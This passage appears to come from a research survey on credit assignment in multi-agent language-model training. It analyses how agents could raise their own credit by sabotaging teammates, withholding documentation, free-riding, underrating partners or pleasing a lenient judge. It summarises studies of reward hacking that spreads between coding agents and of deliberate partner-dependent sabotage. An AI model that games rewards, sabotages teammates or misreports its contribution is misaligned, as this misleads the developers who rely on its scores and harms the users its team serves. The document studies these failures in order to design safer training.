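Sabotage that makes the run fail completely earns no Shapley credit, because the run is then scored by searching for the first error instead. But A may still escape blame if its message looks harmless and the damage first shows in B's reply. The search then stops at B's reply, and B learns in training to write something else.

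### How damage reaches the comparison run

Damage can get into the run without A in several ways.

- Shared files, databases and memory: The replay rule of Yang and colleagues covers only messages. A file that A overwrote stays overwritten unless the developer restores it separately. A false note in long-term memory can also mislead B in later tasks.
- Masking: A doesn't need to touch a file, because masking keeps B's recorded messages. If A gives B the wrong date format, B's faulty query stays in the record after A's message disappears, and B looks unable to do the work alone.
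- Unrecorded state: A might use up the team's quota of database queries, so that B's solo run starts with none left. Chen and colleagues assume that a system has hidden state of this kind unless someone can show otherwise, and C3 then has no guarantee.
- A weaker partner: Re-runs use B's current weights. If many rounds of training alongside A have taught B to leave the work to A, $v(B)$ is low even in a clean environment.

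A damaged file and a weaker partner, B, both raise A's credit, but training reinforces only the damage. Training compares the credit for what A wrote in each run with the average across runs. A damages the file in only some runs, so those runs get the extra credit, which reinforces the damage. B's weights are the same in every run, so B's weakness raises A's credit equally in all of them, and subtracting the average cancels the increase.

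Standard training therefore doesn't directly teach A to degrade B over many updates, but it can keep B weak once B has stopped contributing. While A does all the work, B's messages hardly affect the score, so B has little to learn from. A's inflated credit could also mislead a developer who uses it to decide which agents to keep.

### Becoming indispensable

An agent can raise its credit without damaging anything by withholding what its team-mates need to work without its help. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), a laboratory study of people competing for pay, counts concealing information as sabotage, along with refusing to cooperate, passing on false information and destroying tools.

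Suppose only A has worked out how a company's database is organised. A scores 1 alone, B scores 0 alone, and together they score 1, so A's Shapley share is 1. If A writes documentation that B can read, B's solo score $v(B)$ rises to 1. The team is now more robust, but A's Shapley share drops to 0.5 and its leave-one-out credit drops from 1 to 0. A can therefore get more credit by withholding the documentation, even if this lowers the team's score. If A alone and the team each score only 0.9 because B can't check A's work, A's Shapley share is 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it shares the documentation.

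The documentation lowers A's credit only if it is still available in the run without A. If the re-run removes A's notes along with its messages, $v(B)$ is 0 whether A shares them or not, so A has no reason to withhold them. The same reset also prevents agents from gaining credit through sabotage.

In the data-analysis team, the Planner has a Shapley share of only 0.2 because the other two agents score 0.4 without it. Suppose the Planner renames the tables in the shared database under a scheme that only its plans explain. If the new names persist, the other two score 0 without the Planner. All three agents are then necessary, so each gets a third of the team score. The Planner's share rises to 0.33 if the team still scores 1, and the Planner gains as long as the team scores more than 0.6.

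An agent can also sabotage its own stand-in. In an earlier example, a Database agent that always succeeded had a contribution of only 0.3 to the full team, because a smaller model in its place succeeded 70% of the time. If the agent labels its columns with codes that the smaller model can't read, and the labels persist, the stand-in fails and the agent's contribution rises to 1. The user gets the same answer either way. This is related to causing errors to repair them, but the agent never has to make a visible repair.

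### When credit and team score move together

The theory of difference rewards explains why the reset matters so much. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, study networks in which a separate learning agent controls each router and tries to maximise its own reward. They call such a system factored if any change in an agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the whole system's score.

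Rewards that add up to the system's score don't guarantee this. In one of their examples, two routers each have a packet to send. A shared link costs $x^3$ when it carries $x$ packets, and each router also has a private link that costs 2 per packet. A single packet on the shared link costs 1, so both routers choose it. The total cost is then 8, while the private links would have cost 4. Each router raises the total by trying to lower its own cost, even though the individual costs add up to that total. Yang and colleagues list the conservation of credit as one of their guarantees, but conservation alone doesn't align the agents with the team.

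What does work is a reward of the form

$$g_i = G - D_{-i},$$

where $G$ is the team score and $D_{-i}$ can depend on anything except what agent $i$ does. The proof takes one step. If agent $i$ changes its behaviour, $D_{-i}$ stays the same, so $g_i$ and $G$ change by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the result in this general form.

Leave-one-out credit fits the formula when A can't affect $v(B)$. In the table, a clean re-run keeps $v(B)$ at 1, so sabotage lowers both A's credit and the team's score by 0.2. If the damage persists in the re-run, $v(B)$ falls by 1, so A's credit rises by 0.8 while the team's score still falls by 0.2.

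The Shapley value doesn't fit the formula even with perfect resets, because it also includes A's score in teams without B. Suppose A and B are both needed, so each gets 0.5 of a team score of 1. A speaks first and fills its opening message with an attempt at B's work. When the training procedure removes B, it replays the episode from B's first turn and keeps everything before it, including A's message, so A's solo score rises from 0 to 0.5. In the full team, the message confuses B, and the team score falls from 1 to 0.8. A's Shapley share is now $(0.5 + 0.8 - 0)/2 = 0.65$, and B's is 0.15. Leave-one-out credit would have cut A's reward from 1 to 0.8.

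Yang and colleagues discuss this risk as credit hoarding, where one agent dominates the workflow and suppresses the others. They argue that efficiency and symmetry leave little to gain from it. But efficiency fixes only the sum of the shares, and symmetry applies only to agents that contribute equally, so shares of 0.65 and 0.15 satisfy both axioms. With clean re-runs, training on the Shapley value rewards A for raising a weighted average of the scores of all teams that include A, of which the full team is only one.

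### Why taking turns makes this harder

Wolpert and Tumer build their comparison term by setting the agent's action and everything it affected (its "effect set") to zero. They call the resulting reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. The zeroed version doesn't have to be a possible course of events, so the system doesn't have to be re-run.

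This is harder in a conversation, where the effect set of an opening message is usually the rest of the run, because every later message may depend on it. Masking removes only A's messages and keeps B's replies, so the comparison still depends on what A wrote. Removing the replies too would satisfy the condition, but it would leave nothing to grade. The comparison term would then be a constant, and A's reward would be the team score minus that constant.

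A clean re-run gives a more informative comparison but, like CCPO's solo score, does not change the incentives. Leave-one-out credit is then as safe against sabotage as the shared score, and as weak against free-riding.

An agent with several turns can also mislead a team-mate early to gain credit later. If the procedure removes only A's second message, B still reads the first one. If the first message is misleading, B fails without the second, so the second looks more valuable. C3 instead compares alternatives that A might have written at the same point. Their credits average to zero whether or not an earlier message misled B, so on average A gains no extra credit later from having misled B. This protection requires each alternative to start from the same state. If the alternatives share a file system, one that damages a file can lower the scores of those that run after it and look better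 by comparison.

Wolpert and Tumer don't fully meet their own condition in practice. They leave out effects that pass through other agents' learning, as well as some effects on routing decisions, and acknowledge that a reward with an incomplete effect set is not exactly factored. They accept this because a smaller effect set makes the reward less noisy. The approximation worked well in their simulations, where costs per packet were up to 32% higher under the standard shortest-path method than under theirs. But a router only chooses where to send packets, while an agent that can write files and persuade its team-mates has many more ways to exploit the omitted effects.

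### Credit by rank

Even accurate credit can encourage sabotage if training then divides a fixed total reward among the agents or rewards them by rank. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a fixed total of 1 in proportion to the useful work each has done. If A does 6 units and B does 4, A gets 0.6. If A ruins half of B's work, A gets 6/8 = 0.75.

Yang and colleagues define a credit ratio that behaves this way. It is an agent's Shapley share divided by the team score. After sabotage with a clean re-run, both agents have 0.4 of the 0.8 total, so both ratios are still 0.5 and the ratio no longer reflects A's loss. With persistent damage, A's ratio is 1.125. The framework multiplies the ratio by the team score before using it as a reward, which restores the loss. But Yang and colleagues also suggest training small models to predict the ratios, and a developer who used those predictions directly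 as rewards would lose the deterrent.

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) models workers whose rewards depend on how they compare with their colleagues. A worker can win by producing more or by damaging a rival's output, and a bigger gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay encourages both. Lazear concludes that narrowing this gap somewhat among competing workers is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.

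Harbring and Irlenbusch use a version with three workers that makes the incentive easy to calculate. Worker $i$ chooses an effort $e_i$ and a level of sabotage $s_i$, which lowers the output of both rivals. Output is

$$y_i = e_i + \varepsilon_i - \sum_{j \neq i} s_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is luck between −60 and 60. Effort costs $e_i^2/70$ and sabotage costs $s_i^2/20$. In equilibrium, one more unit of either raises the chance of winning by 1/120. Each worker therefore increases both until the cost of another unit equals $\Delta/120$, where $\Delta$ is the pay gap. This gives

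$$e^* = \frac{7\Delta}{24}, \qquad s^* = \frac{\Delta}{12}.$$

With the largest gap in the experiment, $\Delta = 192$, effort is 56 and sabotage is 16. Each worker loses 16 to each of two team-mates, so average output is only 56 − 32 = 24. Nobody gains an advantage, since each worker still wins one time in three. Total pay doesn't appear in either formula, so raising everyone's pay equally leaves the incentive to sabotage unchanged.

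### Two experiments with people

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested these predictions with 336 students in groups of one principal and three workers. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, the principal chose the total pay and the gap, and then the workers chose their effort and sabotage. In the main version, the instructions called the two choices A and B instead of using words such as "sabotage".

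| Main version | Equal pay | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output | 13.6 | 16.0 |

Effort rose by about half under pay by rank, but sabotage nearly doubled, so output hardly improved. In a regression that includes two other versions of the experiment, the largest pay gap added 20.9 units of effort and 8.2 units of sabotage per worker. Since each worker has two rivals, sabotage cancelled about 16 of the 20.9 units. Effort and sabotage both responded less than the model predicts. Some workers also sabotaged under equal pay, where it only cost them money.

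In one of the other versions, the instructions described a workplace and called sabotage by its name, and average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. In another, the principal and workers could message each other. Sabotage fell to 4.4, and average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Part of this change came from principals offering equal pay more often, in 60% of rounds with chat compared with 29% without it. The direct effect of chat on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when the players had no future cooperation to protect.

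The second experiment shows how people can sabotage each other through evaluations. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid 160 students to prepare letters and hand-address envelopes for 30 minutes in groups of eight. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes of the other seven and rated their quality. A postal worker also assessed the envelopes independently. Under the basic scheme, students earned one dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the best producer also received a 25-dollar bonus. In another version of the tournament, the students' assessments of each other helped determine their pay and the winner.

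| Average per student | Basic scheme | Tournament | Tournament with peer assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when only the supervisor's assessment counted. When peer assessments counted too, students understated each other's output by about two envelopes and produced less than under the basic scheme. They mainly undercounted the envelopes of students who had produced more than they had. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

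Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in real output to expected sabotage. Only 60% of the students in that version expected an accurate count, and the difference in output vanished once the analysis controlled for this expectation. But it was after the work was over that the researchers asked students what they had expected, so the students' experience may have influenced their answers. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

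Both experiments support Lazear's account of the incentive, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a team of language models. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's design, sabotage costs more than effort to reflect the work of hiding it, but an agent can write a misleading message as easily as a helpful one. People also have emotional motives for sabotage, which a weight update can reinforce without any such motive. Students in the ordinary tournament underrated their rivals by almost one envelope even though they gained nothing by it, which Carpenter and colleagues interpret as an emotional response to competition. The closest parallel in a team of language models is a credit rule that lets agents judge each other's messages and then rewards them by rank.

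### When group-relative training creates a contest

After subtracting the group's average reward, methods such as GRPO usually divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

This sets team-mates against each other, as a tournament would, only if their rewards from the same run are in the same group.

Usually the group consists of whole runs. Suppose a team attempts a task eight times and scores 1 in seven runs and 0.8 in a run with sabotage. The average is 0.975, so every message in the sabotaged run, including the saboteur's, gets a credit of −0.175 before scaling. Agent A can't improve its position by hurting agent B, because both get the same credit. The runs do compete with each other, but this is harmless unless they share an environment, in which case one run can gain by damaging files that the others need.

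Comparing A's credit with A's own credit in other runs doesn't make team-mates compete either. B's credit doesn't enter A's average, so the normalisation gives A no added reason to harm B. CCPO compares its Thinker's credit in this way, and C3 compares alternative versions of a single message. Persistent damage can still distort the credit before training normalises it.

Team-mates compete when training compares their separate credits within one run. With two agents, A's result before scaling is $(r_A - r_B)/2$, so lowering B's credit raises A's result. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns any difference into +1 for the agent that is ahead and −1 for the other. Suppose A has a credit of 0.5 and B has 0.6. If A's sabotage lowers these to 0.45 and 0.4, A moves from −1 to +1 although both agents did worse. The incentive to sabotage remains even if the credits are perfectly accurate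 and the re-runs perfectly clean.

In a group of $n$ team-mates, suppose sabotage costs A an amount $c$ and one team-mate an amount $\delta$. Before scaling, A's result changes by

$$\frac{\delta - (n-1)c}{n}.$$

With three agents, sabotage benefits A if the victim loses more than twice as much credit as A. Pooling several runs weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If training puts the credits of three agents from eight runs into one group of 24, sabotage benefits A before scaling only if the victim loses more than 23 times as much as A. This can still happen when the sabotage barely reduces A's own credit.

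## What has been observed in trained teams

The calculations so far show when gaming benefits an agent, but agents may not learn to do it. Researchers have measured agents that please a weak judge and agents that leave the work to a team-mate. There is much less evidence of agents copying or sabotaging a team-mate for credit.

### One judge and three ways to divide its score

The most direct test is Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford University course project that was not peer reviewed. Three agents solve programming problems in a group chat of up to eight turns. Each is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own small set of trainable weights. They are told that the chat is private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reads the chat and the final code and returns a score from 0 to 1. This judge never sees the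 unit tests, which a separate program runs and records without affecting training. The over-reward gap is the judge's score minus the true pass rate.

The three-agent teams differ only in their credit rule. Under the shared reward, every agent gets the judge's score. Under direct grading, the judge also grades each agent's contribution. Under counterfactual credit, the procedure replaces one agent's messages with newly sampled ones, leaves the others' messages unchanged, and has the judge score the altered transcript. The agent's credit is the original score minus the new one. Park calls this rule COMA, although the original COMA used a trained critic.

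Each version trained for 240 steps on 200 problems, with five random seeds. The results below come from 50 other problems, with standard errors across seeds.

| Credit rule | True pass rate | Judge's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, direct grade for each | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
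| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The gap under counterfactual credit is 0.22 smaller than under either of the other team rules. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors against the shared reward and about 4 against direct grades, which is fairly good evidence that the rules led to different outcomes. The evidence for a difference in pass rates is weaker, since counterfactual credit leads the shared reward by 0.10, or 1.5 standard errors. The gap under counterfactual credit also isn't clearly smaller than the single agent's.

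The shared reward produced the same gap as direct grades, although Park had expected direct grades to make gaming worse because they give each agent its own proxy to exploit. Park also concludes, on weak evidence, that the effect of the credit rule grows with training. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under direct grades, so the difference between the two only rose from 0.21 to 0.22.

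### What a small gap means

The judge was lenient, giving failing programs an average score of 0.61 across all the tests, compared with 0.73 for correct ones. About half of the programs failed, and roughly four in five of those still scored at least 0.5. In one case, the judge praised the team's "discussion and peer review" and gave a score of 0.8 to code that failed.

Since the gap is a difference between two averages, it can be small even when the judge is useless. If a team passes 60% of the tests, a judge that gives every program 0.6 will have a gap of zero. The scores of 0.63 and 0.60 show only that the averages are close, though Park interprets them as near agreement between the judge and the tests.

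The gap also shrinks when a team solves more problems. Suppose the judge gave every team 0.61 for failing programs and 0.73 for correct ones. A team with pass rate $p$ would then have a gap of

$$0.61 + 0.12p - p = 0.61 - 0.88p.$$

The estimate is 0.08 at the counterfactual team's pass rate and 0.17 at the shared-reward team's, so the pass rates alone account for about 0.09 of the 0.22 difference. The rest suggests that the shared-reward team had become better at pleasing the judge.

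### Why counterfactual credit may have helped

It's surprising that counterfactual credit helped at all. As with CCPO's solo score, subtracting the comparison score should not change the average weight update, so a message that fools the judge should get the same advantage over an honest one under both rules.

One possible explanation is Park's unusual use of the credit. Training compares the judge's score for a run with the average of four runs on the same problem, which gives a positive or negative advantage, and then multiplies this advantage by the agent's credit. Suppose a run scores 0.4 when the average is 0.6, and would have scored 0.7 if one agent had written something else. That agent's credit is −0.3. Multiplying it by the run's negative advantage gives a positive number, so training makes the agent's harmful messages more likely. If a team-mate's messages helped in the same run,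 training makes them less likely. If the code follows this description, the results provide little evidence about leave-one-out credit in its usual form.

The multiplication could also weaken training. With two other agents' messages still in the transcript, replacing the third agent's messages may hardly change the judge's score, which would make the credit and the update small. The counterfactual team may therefore have had less pressure to learn what the judge scores highly, which would fit its lower judge score. It still learned something, since its pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, compared with 0.15 under the shared reward.

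The untrained team's pass rate on the 50 test problems would help separate these explanations, but Park doesn't report it. If the untrained team already passed about 60%, counterfactual credit mainly avoided the harm the other rules caused.

Park also checked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. In the three-agent teams, the judge's score changed by at most 0.03, and Park concludes that there was little free-riding. This test can't rule out free-riding, because replacing a free-rider would also leave the score unchanged. The project did not test for copying or sabotage, and it used only one pair of models and one kind of task.

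### A team-mate that stops contributing

Zhang and colleagues found better evidence of free-riding in ReMA, an existing two-agent system. One agent plans and monitors the solution of a math problem, and the other does the reasoning. Both use the same weights with different instructions, and both receive the shared score.

To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often only summarised or copied what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

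The term in the training formula that Zhang and colleagues partly blame was meant to stop training from favouring long runs. It divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two runs start the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. The message where they diverge gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/6 in the longer one, so training reinforces the choice that led to the shorter run three times as strongly. Early in training, runs in which an agent left blanks or only summarised tended to have fewer turns, so this weighting favoured them.

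The paper also claims that shorter runs get a smaller penalty when they fail, but its formula gives them a larger one. With an advantage of −1, the weights are −1/2 for the short run and −1/6 for the long one. The term therefore favours inactivity mainly on problems that the team usually solves, and should push towards longer runs on problems it usually fails.

The proposed method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds credit for influence. To estimate a message's influence, it deletes the message from the history and measures how much the probability of the next message changes. It then averages this change over messages with a similar meaning from other runs, so the estimate depends less on wording. It also rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

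With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks. A single agent averaged 55.1% and ReMA 52.0%, so ReMA's team, which had a lazy member, did worse than one agent working alone. On the four benchmarks used to test the components, Dr. MAMR's average fell from 50.0% to 45.0% when the researchers put the division back, and to 43.6% when they removed the credit for influence. These averages include AIME24, where one problem is worth more than three points, so it isn't clear which component matters more.

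Both agents' influence rose under Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because training directly rewarded influence. The higher accuracy is stronger evidence. Rewarding influence gives little credit for copying, because the original message remains when the copy is removed. But it is risky, because a misleading message that changes what a team-mate does next has a lot of influence. The credit for a correct final answer discourages such messages, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it is strong enough to prevent them.

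### What CCPO shows about free-riding

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* argues that its credit method discourages free-riding because a redundant Thinker gets zero credit. To check this, the researchers removed the Thinker after training and let the Solver answer alone.

| Base model | MATH500 accuracy with the Thinker | Without the Thinker |
|---|---|---|
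| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6 | 76.0 |

The Thinker seems to help the smallest model. For the other two, the difference is only seven or eight problems out of 500, from a single training run each. More importantly, the table has no figures for teams trained on the shared reward. Their Thinkers might have been just as useful, so the check can't show that CCPO reduced free-riding. The paper also plots the credit for helpful, redundant and harmful contributions, which separate as intended. But the plot describes how the formula scores contributions, and the Thinker could still have learned to be idle.

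### When a model knows its share

The lazy agent in ReMA learned its behaviour from weight updates. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows that some models also withhold help when they can read in their instructions that helping doesn't pay. In the main test, an agent can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. Alternatively, it can pay a cost $k$ to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. If it helps, the team succeeds. This is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets a share $\alpha$ of it, so helping pays only if

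$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

With $k = 0.2$ and equal shares, an agent that helps loses 0.55 and gains 0.5. A self-interested agent therefore refuses, although helping would give the two agents a combined net gain of 0.45.

Three of the five models tested switched from not helping to helping close to this threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped in 405 decisions where its share was just too small, and always helped in 405 where it was just large enough. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved similarly near the threshold. But understanding the payoffs doesn't always lead to free-riding. Claude Fable 5 answered questions about the payoffs correctly and still helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff.

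A second experiment used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own scored games and rewrites its instructions. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, this raised the team's success rate from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents paid to help each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the games used for optimisation, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the agents had learned to avoid it without asking. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version of the game and to 0% in another. Avoiding the option earned the full score under the rules, so the agents had not cheated, but anyone looking only at the team score would have believed that they had learned to help each other.

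### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* shows that agents can also learn ways to cheat from one another. Researchers at Meta and Duke University trained single coding agents with leaky tests, which an agent could pass without solving the problem. Some learned to exploit the tests, and the researchers then placed these agents in teams with 14 clean models, whose weights stayed fixed. A submission counted as a hack if it contained a known exploit, passed the leaky tests and failed a stricter check.

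In the simplest set-up, a clean model saw code that a cheating agent had written for other tasks and then wrote its own. With ten examples from one cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Examples from a second cheating agent had much less effect on most of the easily influenced models. The researchers suggest this is because the first agent's exploit looked like ordinary test code, while the second's seemed unrelated to the task.

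GPT-5.5 had a low hacking rate on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the errors, it hacked in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. Exploits also spread through plans. When the first cheating agent acted as a planner, all 13 coding models tested produced some hacks.

The researchers also built chains in which each model learns from the previous one's passing code. They derive a factor that determines whether a rare exploit spreads,

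$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where $k$ is the number of examples each model sees, $\theta_1$ is the chance that it hacks when exactly one example is a hack, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none is. The exploit spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and $\theta_1 = 0.06$, the factor is 0.6 for a model that passes half its tasks honestly, but 1.5 for one that passes a fifth. Honest solutions dilute the exploit, so hard tasks favour it. On hard tasks, hacks became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the original cheating agent took part only in the first step. The comments justifying the exploit also became more persuasive.

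Cheating also affected how teams assigned work and combined code. In one experiment, an orchestrator chose one of four coders for each task, based on their earlier code and test results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same model. In another experiment, an aggregator combined the code of four coders into a final submission. Hacks often survived when only the cheating agent had passed the tests, but almost never when a clean coder had passed too.

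These agents raised the team score dishonestly, and leave-one-out credit would have rewarded them for it. It would also have given a cheating agent a reason not to share its exploit with teammates, as with the database documentation, while a shared reward would not. These conclusions follow from the formula, and the study did not test them.

Asking coders to check their own work reduced hacking in every model tested, though most models still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers approved more hacks when shown that the code had passed the leaky tests. When the reviewers' objections went back to the team for revision, the rate of delivered hacks fell to zero or close to it with several of the reviewers. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

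### The failure modes in Zhang's survey

Zhang's survey lists five ways in which agent teams exploit their rewards. Zhang writes that published work has directly measured at least two of them, but doesn't say which. For most of the five, Zhang names methods that include a remedy. The remedies show that the methods' designers worried about the problem, but not how often it occurred.

- Idle parallel agents: an orchestrator that earns a bonus for parallel work can launch sub-agents that do nothing useful. The survey's source is Kimi K2.5, whose reward includes a term for sub-agents that finish their work. It gives no figures on how often idle agents appeared.
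- Free-riding: the survey names SHARP, which uses Shapley credit, and Dr. MAS, which normalises each agent's rewards separately. The fall in influence that Zhang and colleagues recorded is a direct measurement of this problem.
- Padding: agents write longer messages when a judge scores them. According to Zhang, this has appeared in debates between agents, and a method called Debate-as-Reward avoids it by rewarding how the debate ends. The clearest measurements come from single models that repeated steps to please a judge.
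- Needless tool calls: two methods, MATPO and Agent Lightning, make the reward for using a tool depend on the outcome of the task. The survey has no figures here either, but the video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence and often stopped before editing is a measured example in a single agent.
- Judge collusion: if the judge and the agents come from the same model family, they can drift together until the judge's scores carry no information. CriticLean, one of the few remedies in the survey, trains its critic against a program that checks formal proofs. The judge in Park's experiment came from the same family as the agents, but its weights were frozen, so only the agents could drift.

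Zhang also observes in the survey that reported gains tend to be smaller for methods with many reward signals than for methods with few. More opportunities for gaming could explain this, but the methods use different tasks and baselines, and Zhang treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

### Copying and sabotage for credit

A limited search of preprints published since June 2025 found no trained team in which an agent learned to copy or sabotage a team-mate to raise its own credit. Older research on multi-agent learning may contain an example. The copying in ReMA isn't one, because both agents received the same score, so copying could not move credit between them.

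The CCPO paper includes a second method, SEPO, that could reward a mild form of sabotage. The Thinker and the Solver each rate themselves and each other, and the ratings determine each agent's weight $w_i$, with the two weights adding up to about 1. Without an optional centring step, an agent receives $1 + 0.2w_i$ if the final answer is right and $-1 - 0.2w_i$ if it is wrong. An agent can raise its own weight by underrating its partner. This earns it more when the team succeeds and costs it more when the team fails. If $p$ is the chance of success, raising the weight by $d$ changes the expected reward by

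$$0.2\,d\,(2p - 1).$$

Underrating a partner therefore raises an agent's average reward whenever the team succeeds more than half the time, provided that training also reinforces the text of the ratings. The gain is small. Suppose self-ratings and partner ratings count equally and every honest rating is 0.8. If the Thinker lowers its rating of the Solver to 0.2, the Thinker's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, which adds 0.023 to its reward for a right answer.

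The paper acknowledges that such ratings may be exploitable but doesn't report whether they stayed honest. SEPO was often about as accurate as the shared reward, so any dishonesty did no obvious damage. But the students who undercounted their rivals' envelopes show why the ratings need to be checked separately from accuracy.

The nearest case of learned sabotage comes from research on agents that must cooperate with strangers. To train such an agent, researchers need a set of partners that play in different ways. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, describe a common way to produce them. Training rewards each new partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the others:

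$$J = J_{\text{self}} - \lambda \max_{k} J_{\text{cross}, k},$$

where $J_{\text{self}}$ is its score with its copy, $J_{\text{cross}, k}$ is its score with partner $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The aim is to produce styles of play that don't fit together. But Loo and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 in which agents found a shortcut. They learned a "handshake", a way of telling whether they were playing with their own copy, and played badly on purpose if they were not.

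This shows that training can produce sabotage that depends on the partner. But the objective directly rewarded low scores with other partners, while a flawed credit rule rewards sabotage only when the damage happens to distort the comparison. An agent would have to find that much weaker reward by trial and error or by reasoning about how training assigns credit.

The known remedy in this setting is to start some games between an agent and its copy from positions that arose in games with strangers. The agent can then no longer rely on the handshake to tell whether its partner is a copy, and it lowers its own score if it plays badly in those positions. Loo and colleagues generate these games with a learned model of the environment and report that this reduces sabotage in a two-player cooking game.

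## Design rules and how to test them

There is still too little evidence from trained teams to show which credit rule is safe, so a developer has to reason from the incentives each one creates. Many of those incentives depend on choices the developer makes before training, such as which rewards to add up, what to reset before a re-run and whose credit to count together. Each of the five design rules below removes some kinds of gaming but has a drawback. Calculations are original unless a source is cited.

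### Keep the verified outcome dominant

A judge's score should never give a failed run a higher reward than a successful one. The reward that Gao and colleagues tested broke this rule, because six useless steps could earn more than a correct answer. SEPO, the second method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, follows the rule by limiting how much the judge's score can add to the reward.

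A program checks the final answer, and each agent earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The agents also rate themselves and each other, and each agent's reward shifts by 0.2 times its weight in those ratings. With optional centring, the shift is instead 0.2 times the difference between that weight and its average over the attempts at the same problem. Either way, a right answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8, so impressive messages can't make up for a wrong answer.

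SEPO adds little computation because it needs no re-runs, but it also does little to improve accuracy. The paper compares SEPO with the shared reward on five mathematics benchmarks in each of three set-ups, using GSPO, an optimiser related to GRPO. SEPO scored higher in six of the fifteen comparisons, lower in three and the same in six. The largest differences, +10 and −7.5 points, are both on AMC23, where one problem is worth 2.5 points. The paper describes its methods as outperforming the shared reward, but these single runs don't support that claim for SEPO.

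The limit can also disappear when training rescales the rewards. Suppose the team solves a problem in all four attempts. An agent's weight is 0.5 in three of them and 0.62 in the fourth, where it underrated its partner. Without centring, its rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.124. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the last reward into +1.73, the same value a correct answer would get if the other three attempts were wrong. The ratings therefore determine the whole update on problems that the team always solves, which become more common as training succeeds.

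A developer can avoid this by skipping groups in which every attempt has the same verified result, or by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. With the second method, the fourth attempt gets only +0.018.

The limit on the judged bonus must be smaller when scores are graded. In the data-analysis team, an exact match might score 1 and a partially correct estimate 0.85. A bonus of up to 0.2 could raise the estimate's score to 1.05, so the bonus has to stay below 0.15.

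This rule doesn't help if the agents can game the check, as the coding agents with leaky tests did. It also requires a check, and for many tasks the only available evaluator is another judge.

### Remove auxiliary rewards before training ends

Some useful behaviour is so rare at first that training on results alone never finds it. Moonshot met this problem with its agent swarm, in which an orchestrator decides whether to launch sub-agents and what each should do. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, calls serial collapse. The team added two auxiliary rewards to the score for the task:

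$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

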